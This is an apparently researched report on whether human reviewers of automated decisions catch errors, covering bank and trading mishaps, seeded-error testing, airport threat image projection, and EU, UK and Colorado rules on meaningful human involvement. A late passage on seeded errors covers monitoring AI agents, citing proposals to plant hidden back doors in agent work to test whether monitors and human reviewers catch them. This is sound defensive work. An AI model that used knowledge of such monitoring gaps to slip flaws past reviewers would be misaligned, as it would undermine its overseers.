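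To keep the principal inside the bank, the first employee had to enter an internal account in three separate fields, but he filled in only one. A federal judge later found that all three people believed this was enough. Because they shared this misunderstanding of the software, the second and third approvals added no protection. If each person had independently missed 30% of errors, fewer than 3% would have got past all three. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but this didn't help because the interest was supposed to leave and the warning didn't state the amount.

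Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A judge let them keep it in 2021, but an appeals court reversed his ruling the next year.

In April 2024 Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which cites the Financial Times, a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the bank processed the transaction, and Citi reversed the credit hours later. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that no money left the bank and that Citi said the error had no impact on the bank or the client.

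The third employee, who was not an approver of the transaction, noticed a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025). The check that worked therefore used different information. A bank that wants more from a second approver can give her a separate source, such as the loan agreement or the day's expected cash flow, instead of the screen her colleague has just approved. Its software should also reject impossible amounts, such as $81 trillion.

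These two cases became known because they went spectacularly wrong. They can't show how many errors Citi's second approvers catch on ordinary days.

### Recorded reasons and the clinical facts

Doctors have long had to give reasons for overriding software warnings. If a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, many prescribing systems display a warning and prompt her for a reason to continue. She might choose "will monitor as recommended" from a list. Here the software checks the doctor, but the record has the same weakness as a reviewer's written reason, because she can enter it without doing what it describes.

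Slight and colleagues (2013) compared clinicians' reasons for overriding drug-interaction warnings with patients' charts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They examined 496 overridden warnings and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43 (36%). In 78 of the 496 cases, the clinician said the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers sometimes found no evidence that the patient had.

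The 36% shouldn't be taken as typical, because the researchers chose the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, and a chart may leave out a blood test done elsewhere. A recorded reason is still useful when someone can check it, as an auditor could with "will monitor potassium weekly" but not with "clinically appropriate".

The study had no comparison group that could override warnings without giving a reason, so it can't show whether the requirement changed what clinicians did. They overrode about 60% of the warnings even though they had to give a reason. How often overrides are justified depends on the kind of warning. In a study of outpatient prescriptions, Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged 92% of allergy warning overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of warnings about kidney function.

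### Who has to explain

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on and how. The Guardian reported in November 2024, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office said that the tool helped staff prioritise work and that a person reviewed every recommendation.

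A rule that requires an explanation only for rejections favours acceptance. Suppose an official has three minutes for each case and an explanation takes five. If she rejects 20 of the day's 100 recommendations, she spends an extra hour and 40 minutes writing. When she is undecided, accepting saves her time and leaves nothing in her own words for a supervisor to criticise. Her agreement rate then partly reflects her wish to avoid writing explanations.

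A reasonable defence of the rule is that overrides can be mistakes too, as they often were among the bail judges. Making overrides take extra effort also doesn't always produce near-total agreement. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline "mandatory" investigations, yet they often declined them. The Home Office rule's effect on decisions is unknown without a comparison of officials who work with and without it.

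An agency could ask for equal effort on acceptances and rejections by having the official name the fact that decided each case. At a thousand files a week, she would soon be writing stock phrases. It would take less work to require reasons for all rejections and for a random sample of acceptances, chosen only after she has decided so that she can't know in advance which acceptances she might have to explain.

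### 711 warnings in one box

Warnings are another way to make a reviewer stop and think. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure, which should have shown the order's value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a data feed had failed and the software had used a price of −1, so the figure was −58,000,000, which looked right.

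A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the optional ones with one click. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, reports that 65 warnings could not be overridden and that these blocked $248 billion of the order. The trader next saw a confirmation box with the remaining total, about $196 billion, and clicked "OK".

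Other controls suspended most of what was left, but the system sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe in 14 minutes, and Citi lost $48 million. Two monitoring teams failed to alert the trader. As with the $81 trillion credit, a person caught the error by looking at different information. The trader looked at a separate risk system, which showed a position of minus $800 million and falling instead of the expected plus $1.1 billion.

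A log of this trade could look excellent, because it would show that an authorised person dismissed each warning and then confirmed the exact order. But the regulators put much of the blame on the system's design and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA criticised Citi for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them, and noted that the New York desk had used a fixed limit on the total value of an order since 2013. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

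A required reason might have slowed the trader down, but a truthful answer such as "hedging a client trade" would not have exposed the error. Asking for the expected value would have been better, because the software could then have compared $58 million with $196 billion and blocked the order.

### Accountable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested several kinds of accountability with students in a simulated flight task like the one above. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable. Making them answer for their speed or for how well they kept the aircraft on target did not have this effect.

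If a manager in an insurer's claims department tracks how many files a medical director closes per hour, the director is accountable for speed. Holding him accountable for accuracy takes more work, because someone has to look for his errors.

The effect was weaker in professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable produced no significant change, possibly because pilots already feel responsible enough that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer can create the feeling.

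Telling people they are responsible may not be enough to improve review in office work either. In a more recent experiment, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those warned that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those told that the decision was their responsibility did not.

Expecting feedback seems to work better. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, a follow-up to the chemical plant experiment, people who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals. An organisation that pays for two approvers should therefore score each one separately, because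 recording only the joint decision encourages each to rely on the other.

### The effect of the log itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of logging. To do that, researchers would have to compare how many errors are caught by reviewers who know the system records their decisions under their names and by reviewers who do the same work unrecorded. The accountability experiments changed what people expected to answer for, and the feedback experiment changed whether they expected to hear how they had done. Either change could work without a permanent record, and keeping a record need not involve either change.

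In the first chemical plant experiment, people with a partner checked less even though the software recorded every action in both groups. Recording by itself didn't prevent loafing there, but the participants may not have thought about the log, and it had no consequences for them.

An insurer could run the missing test on its own queue by randomly assigning doctors to three groups: one whose reviews carry no name, one whose reviews are named but never read, and one whose reviews are named and who get a monthly score for catching errors planted in the files. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of recording names, and comparing the last two would show the effect of scoring the doctors. In Arizona, the first group would need a separate set of practice files, because the law holds a medical director personally responsible for reviewing each real denial.

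## How to tell from a log whether review is working

An insurer that never runs such an experiment can still use its log to establish fairly reliably whether someone approved each decision before it took effect. It can learn much less from the log alone about whether the reviewer would have noticed a wrong proposal, which it needs second reviews or seeded errors to find out.

### Missing, late and self-approved reviews

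*Conformance checking* (2020) reviews a branch of process mining in which software compares logged events with a model of how the process should run and identifies the deviations.

Take a bank that pays its suppliers automatically. Its rule is that after the last change to a payment, and before the money leaves, an authorised person who didn't make that change must approve it. Software can test every payment against this rule:

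| Payment | Events in order | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software proposes, Lee approves, bank pays | Follows the rule |
| 2 | Software proposes, bank pays, Lee approves | Approval came too late |
| 3 | Software proposes, bank pays | No approval |
| 4 | Shah changes the amount, Shah approves, bank pays | Self-approval |
| 5 | Software proposes, Lee approves, software changes the amount, bank pays | Approval of an earlier version |

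The last two checks work only if the log identifies the user and the exact version, as a review event does.

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014), in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, applied process mining to purchasing data from a global bank. They found payments that nobody had approved, and employees who had carried out steps that the bank's rules reserved for different people. The bank's internal auditors had missed these cases when they examined the same data by conventional methods. One likely reason is that auditors often test a sample, while process mining covers every record. Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of Event Logs*, also looked for employees involved in several violations and for work done at weekends.

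The results are leads for an auditor to follow up. A payment may appear unapproved because a rule exempted it and the system didn't record the exemption. Some violations also go undetected, because two colleagues who share a password or approve each other's payments unread leave a log that follows the rule. Doctor B from the earlier example, who overrode every tenth proposal without opening the file, would also leave such a log.

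### What a long run of approvals means

A doctor who has approved 200 proposals in a row may have had no errors to catch. The chance that *n* cases contain no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of approving all 200. This chance first falls below 5% at 299 cases, or at 2,995 if the system errs in one case in 1,000.

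A reviewer who catches half the errors would approve all 200 about 37% of the time, and one who never looks would always approve them all. The run of approvals should raise some suspicion, but it is weak evidence of which kind of reviewer produced it.

Overall agreement rates have the same weakness. Doctor B agreed with the model as often as Doctor A, who caught eight times as many errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes indicators for human review of software, recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. If the system is known to make errors and a reviewer goes long enough without overriding it, something is wrong. Laboratories that read Pap smears, the test for early signs of cervical cancer, have found that the comparison works less well for reviewers who are already fairly good.

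*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) compared how often each screener at a Montreal laboratory called a smear abnormal with how many of the abnormal smears that screener caught. The correlation was strong (0.83) when the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal smears overall, but fell to 0.28 in the next eight months, when it caught 88%. There was no correlation among a subset of screeners who together caught 95%. The researchers had picked that subset for its good results, which would weaken any correlation, and each group had only 11 to 15 people. Still, a low override rate seems more useful for finding poor reviewers than for showing that the others are good.

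### Time spent, files opened and bulk approvals

A very short review is good evidence that nobody read the file. If Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they can't have read the patients' records. A long review is weak evidence that someone did, because a doctor can open a file and then do something else. If the insurer requires at least two minutes per file, a doctor can leave the file open that long without reading it, and careless reviews will no longer stand out as short.

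Even the time people spend working on a review is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways to help people check the work of AI agents. With a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

A better use of time records is to check whether managers give reviewers enough time. The federal laboratory rules in the eCFR limit anyone who screens smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories from using this limit as a performance target.

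If a doctor approves a denial without opening the discharge notes, he almost certainly didn't check them. If he did open them, he may still have read them badly or looked for the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran generic checks, which would have looked diligent in a log, instead of tests that would have exposed hidden defects. As a result, they missed the defects but felt confident.

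If a log shows that an insurer's doctor approved forty files in the same second, he may have signed them without reading them, or he may have read them that morning and signed them together at noon. The times he opened the files would show which. He could also disguise a batch by clicking through it one file at a time, so the insurer should also check how many files he approves per hour.

### Overrides and differences between reviewers

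The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, to log overrides and the reasons for them. An insurer that has a doctor review its model's decisions can then check how many of his overrides were right. If nine in ten were, the doctor's judgment is good when he disagrees with the model, but that figure leaves out the model's errors that he approved.

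A doctor who knows that his managers distrust perfect agreement can make a few token overrides. If he chooses them at random, most will turn out to be wrong. But he can also override only glaring errors, and then all his overrides will be right even though he may still miss every subtle error.

Errors found after review give a partial count of what reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect in AI-generated work was found during review, after review but before release, or in use. If reviewers found 30 defects and another 10 were found later, reviewers caught at most 75% of the defects, since others may never have been found.

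American laboratories have to search for such errors. When a patient is found to have cancer or a severe precancerous change, the laboratory must re-examine any of her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. Similarly, whenever an outside reviewer overturns a denial, an insurer could reread other denials that the same doctor approved on the same grounds.

Comparing doctors is useful if the insurer assigns files at random, so that each gets a similar mix. Small differences mean little, because doctors who all override 2% of proposals in the long run will mostly have between one and eight overrides in any 200 cases by luck. But if one doctor overrides 1% of several thousand files and another 5%, at least one of them is making many mistakes, though the log can't show which. The laboratory rules require the laboratory to compare each screener's figures with its overall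 figures and explain any discrepancy. A manager who simply pushes everyone towards the average may not make the reviewers more accurate.

### Reviewing a random sample again

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. To do this properly, the insurer draws the sample after the first doctor has decided, so that this doctor can't know which cases to read carefully. A second doctor decides each case without seeing the model's proposal or the first decision, and a third settles disagreements.

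The insurer should sample overrides separately, because they are rare. A hypothetical month might look like this:

| | Approvals | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 9,800 | 200 |
| Cases reviewed again | 400 | 100 |
| Cases where the model was wrong | 4 (1%) | 60 (60%) |
| Estimate for all cases | 98 errors missed | 120 errors caught |

The estimated catch rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 98), or 55%. The other 80 overrides changed correct proposals, which gives a false override rate of about 0.8%. No other method here measures both rates on real cases. But the estimate of missed errors is based on four cases, and its uncertainty alone means the catch rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. To narrow the range, the insurer would have to pay for thousands of second reviews.

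A second reviewer can also miss errors. Before reporting results, American laboratories must have a qualified person rescreen at least 10% of the smears that the first screener called negative. The sample must include randomly chosen cases and patients at higher risk. According to Renshaw and colleagues, most laboratories that measured themselves by rescreening reported catching well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found that the rate was around 80%. In one trial, rescreeners found only 30% of the abnormal smears that the first screener had missed, and none of those with more serious changes.

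Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal smears and the first screener catches 80. If rescreening catches 30% of missed smears, then even rescreening every negative smear will find only six of the 20 missed. The laboratory then counts 86 abnormal smears and reports that its first screener caught 80 of them, or 93%.

Renshaw and colleagues used rapid prescreening as a remedy. Before the full examination, a different person looks at each smear for 45 to 90 seconds and records an opinion that the full screener doesn't see. A pathologist decides any case that either of them flags. If the prescreener finds 60 abnormal smears and the full screener independently catches 50 of those, the full screener's estimated catch rate is 50 ÷ 60, or 83%. The estimate can be accurate even if the prescreener misses many abnormal smears, as long as the ones found are no easier for the full screener than the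 rest. In practice they probably are somewhat easier, so the method may still overestimate the catch rate, though by less than rescreening does.

An insurer could copy this by having a second doctor skim a random sample of files before the medical director sees them. The director must not see the second doctor's opinion and should not know which files were in the sample.

### Seeded errors

The insurer can seed errors instead of waiting for the model to make mistakes. It takes claims whose right answer is well established, attaches wrong proposals and mixes them into the queue. The log marks the seeded cases, but reviewers can't see the mark. After the doctor decides, the system records whether the doctor caught the error and removes the case so that no patient receives a false denial.

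If reviewers catch 62 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 62%. The uncertainty can be calculated with the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With *p* = 0.62, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which comes to (0.639 ± 0.097) ÷ 1.038, or about 52% to 71%. A hundred seeded errors thus give a narrower range than the 400 second reviews of approvals in the previous example.

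If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the share still wrong after review is 0.02 × (1 − 0.62), or 0.76%. In 100,000 decisions, that is 760 errors instead of 2,000. Across the range for the catch rate, between about 580 and 960 errors remain.

This leaves out false overrides, where reviewers change correct proposals, which the insurer can't measure by planting wrong ones. If reviewers also change 1% of the correct proposals, they add 980 errors, for a total of 1,740. Review then reduces errors by only 13%, and if the false override rate were above about 1.3%, it would add more errors than it removes. The insurer therefore also needs to plant correct proposals or recheck overrides.

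All these figures depend on seeded errors being as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers catch 62% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, 1.2% of decisions remain wrong instead of 0.76%. Seeds taken from the model's own past errors are more realistic, but they include only errors that someone found, so they leave out the subtlest ones.

Where the seeds are planted also matters, because seeds placed only in the reviewers' queue don't show how many errors never reach a reviewer. If a bank's reviewers catch 62% of the errors in payments they see but see only a tenth of the payments, they stop about 6% of the errors overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all agent activity and measuring how many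 get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system shows whether it was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of the fake threats must complete extra training and pass a test before returning to the job.

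Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who scored higher on the images also did better in the covert tests, and each standard deviation increase in score raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half.

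But screeners did better on the projected images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. The projected-image scores are therefore good for comparing screeners, or the same screeners over time, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that they would find 90% of real threats. The researchers also had no usable data on false alarms. A screener who presses the button at the slightest doubt would do well in both tests while holding up many harmless bags.

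Whether the images improve detection is less clear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Airports hope that adding fake threats will counteract this, and that regular feedback will motivate staff. But at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system added fake threats to only 2.9% of images, much closer to 2% than to 50%. Their study had no comparison group that worked without fake threats.

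*Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that changing how often targets appear shifts screeners' threshold for raising an alarm. An insurer that increases planted errors to a fifth of its files may therefore make its doctors more suspicious, and they would probably override more proposals that are correct. The catch rate it measures would also be higher than in ordinary work.

The scores are of little use if nobody collects them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that airports had failed to send threat image results to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software. This made it harder for the Transportation Security Administration to evaluate its screeners. GAO now lists its recommendation on this as carried out.

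### Recognising the planted cases

Reviewers may learn to spot fake test cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the image looked artificial, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because they thought no terrorist would hide a weapon there. They judged 8% of threats in bags unrealistic, compared with 65% of threats among loose items in a tray.

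In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same team (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 other screeners on the images to measure how much the artificial look mattered. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The simplest bags inflated the scores much more than this clue did, and leaving them out lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

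An insurer should therefore worry at least as much about planting errors that are too obvious as about revealing which files are fake. For example, a proposal to deny a 70-year-old man's hip operation because he is pregnant tests reviewers very little. Someone who knows the work should check each fake file in advance for difficulty, and for odd formatting or dates that could reveal it is fake.

Seeded errors can also become less useful over time, because reviewers may learn to recognise them. At the airport in Buser's study, the average score rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. They recommend replacing easy images when the average approaches 90%. This takes continuous work, and doctors in a small department may still tell each other about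 the fakes. Reviewing a random sample of real cases a second time is a useful cross-check, since it contains no fakes. If reviewers catch 90% of the seeded errors but the second reviews suggest they catch only 50% of real ones, the insurer should trust the seeded figure less.

The ICO suggests a variant it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This variant has the same limits.

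### Scoring individual reviewers

A department's overall catch rate can hide large differences between reviewers. The Montreal laboratory caught 85% to 88% of abnormal smears overall, but individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that range may have been luck, since one person screened only 281 smears, of which about nine would have been abnormal.

The same problem affects seeded errors. If a doctor catches six out of ten, the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 31% to 83%. Buser and colleagues measured how many projected images it takes before differences between screeners' scores mostly reflect ability. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. Reaching that took 159 images per person in the first half-year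 and 324 in the last, when most scores were high and close together. A doctor who reads 1,000 denials a week, with errors planted in 1% of them, would need 16 to 32 weeks to see that many planted errors.

Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives staff a strong reason to look for fakes instead of real threats. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system does not harm their careers. A target for cases closed per hour could easily cause such harm.

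Monitoring also intrudes on staff. A log of every scroll and pause shows when a doctor takes breaks and how her pace changes through the day, but the evidence on time and opened files suggests that it is a poor guide to whether she catches errors. A seeded test is a better measure and less intrusive, because it needs only the planted case and her decision. It involves deceiving her, which is easier to accept if she knows that the queue contains planted cases, as the airport screeners did, and who will see her results.

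Reporting only departmental averages would protect each doctor's privacy further, but the insurer would not know which doctor misses a third of the errors. A reasonable compromise is to show each doctor her own results, let a supervisor see them only once the doctor has reviewed enough seeded cases, and use them first for training. If a doctor has missed many errors, the insurer has to reopen the real claims she approved. The ICO tells organisations to have a process for this kind of re-review, which works only if the log still links each decision to the person who made it.

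## What laws and AI standards accept as proof of human involvement

Under most laws on automated decisions, the test is whether a person or a machine made the decision, because the affected person's rights often depend on that. The number of errors a reviewer catches is not part of the test. A company that says a person decided may have to prove it, and its review log is usually the best evidence it has.

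### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the loss of a job or the refusal of a loan. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

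Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a human step counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines reject the literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which a company could escape the article by paying someone to click "approve". Green's objection to laws of this kind is that companies can avoid them in this way.

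The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that staff in its risk team had investigated and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic.

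Uber had described its procedure but gave too little evidence about these drivers. It had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, so the court could not tell whether they were able to overrule the software. There was also no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court treated the two approvals as little evidence by themselves, much as PCAOB staff treat a signature on a management review. It ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions.

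A log of review events could have supplied some of the missing evidence by recording the two employees' names, the trip data and software alerts they saw, and their reasons in each driver's case. Uber would still have needed other records to prove the employees' competence, such as records of their training and of the rule that let them keep an account open. The test concerns the quality of the review process, so Uber might well have won if qualified staff had read each file and phoned each driver, even if they usually missed the software's mistakes.

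In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some cases where one company runs the automated system and a person at another company acts on its output. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

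A near-total agreement rate can therefore count against a company in court. It is fair evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the lender's staff were careless.

### The UK's version

The UK rewrote its copy of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new articles have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the definition must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

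Under Article 22C, a company that takes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them about the decision and enable them to respond, to get a person to intervene, and to contest the outcome. British companies can automate most significant decisions if they provide these safeguards, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

This changes a company's incentives. A British lender whose staff approve every refusal in two seconds can now treat the refusals as automated and spend the money from those reviews on people who handle complaints properly. That is more honest than keeping a nominal reviewer, but a person then looks only at cases where the applicant objects, and many applicants never object.

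Under the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the 2025 Act, human involvement is meaningful only if reviewers weigh up the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have assessed its outputs, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated. Frequent agreement alone does not make decisions solely automated, but a company whose reviewers agree 98% of the time needs other evidence that they assessed the outputs. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests override logs and "mystery shopping" as ways to get it.

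### The EDPS checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is the most demanding list of evidence from a data protection authority, but it is voluntary. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance and does not settle where the law requires human oversight.

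Several items would help an institution find out whether its reviewers catch errors:

- It sets performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the system, and reports them to management.
- It regularly introduces artificial anomalies, and measures how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.
- It records and analyses every override.
- It audits a fixed share of its decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.
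- It periodically has reviewers decide without the system's help.

The second item is a seeded-error test, which the EDPS recommends only where it won't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. The checklist also includes a maximum workload per shift and having two people independently oversee high-stakes decisions. After a failure, the institution should look for the root cause instead of a scapegoat, which partly addresses Elish's concern about who takes the blame.

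Override frequency is the weakest of these measures. EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly isn't ready for use. Green would agree, but an institution can apply that advice only if it knows whether frequent overrides reflect a bad system or bad reviewers. The checklist doesn't explain how to calculate an error detection rate, but an institution could calculate one from the anomalies it has planted.

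### Colorado's presumption

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one focused on transparency and disclosure, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The new law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes some tools altogether, including calculators and software that someone uses only to summarise, organise or translate information for human review of administrative processing.

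Under the state attorney general's rules, adopted on November 19, a tool's output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer must then show that the hiring manager saw the output but made up her own mind, a claim employers could make about almost any AI score. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text.

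The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The rules list five kinds, and a good log can help with most of them:

| Evidence in the rules | What the employer could produce | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output | The documents she opened and her notes on the candidate | Whether the score had already shaped her view |
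| The time reasonably necessary | When she opened and closed each file, and how many she had that day | Whether she was reading |
| Authority to conduct her own review | The policy that lets her reject the score | Whether her boss would have held it against her |
| Expertise in the subject | Her qualifications and training | Whether she notices the tool's mistakes |
| A decision that was not consistent with the output | The score beside her decision | Whether the decision was right |

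In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top candidate on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Real hiring usually falls between the two. Suppose a Denver employer has 200 applicants for one job. The manager looks at the ranked list, reads the top 20 applications, interviews eight people and hires one. She has notes on the seven she interviewed and rejected, a little evidence for the 12 whose applications she only read, and none for the other 180, whose files she never opened because of their low scores. The employer should keep evidence for each decision, because proof that the manager generally works carefully won't cover applicants she never considered.

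The fifth kind of evidence is least useful for answering complaints from rejected applicants, who are the most likely to complain. If the tool ranked an applicant first and the manager rejected him, the score plainly did not cause the rejection. But most rejected applicants will have had low scores, so the manager's decision will match the tool's output. An employer might offer the manager's record of overriding the tool in other cases, but hiring professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overrode an AI and were no more likely to do so when its advice was wrong.

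### What follows when the rules apply

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. The employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the applicant asks for human review of the decision, the employer must confirm within ten days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" in that review, according to Staney.

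The second review is a more useful check when AI is banned from it, though the first decision could still influence the reviewer. An employer that logs how often these reviews reverse a rejection would learn of some errors its managers missed. But the figure would cover only applicants who requested a review, and an employer does not have to grant every request. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* had described the proposed rules as listing factors for deciding whether human review is commercially reasonable.

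A company with human reviewers can stay outside California's rules more easily than Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The employer whose manager interviewed every candidate would probably fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's law would cover that employer by default, and the employer would have to argue that it should be excluded.

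### Are the Colorado rules in force?

According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final as of December 3. The law takes effect on January 1, but a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Mills (2026) notes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI filed the suit in April against the law's predecessor.

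Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated or the decision was wrong.

### Objections from business

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the October draft. The draft presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that this would happen more often with more accurate tools, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive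 to pay for human review.

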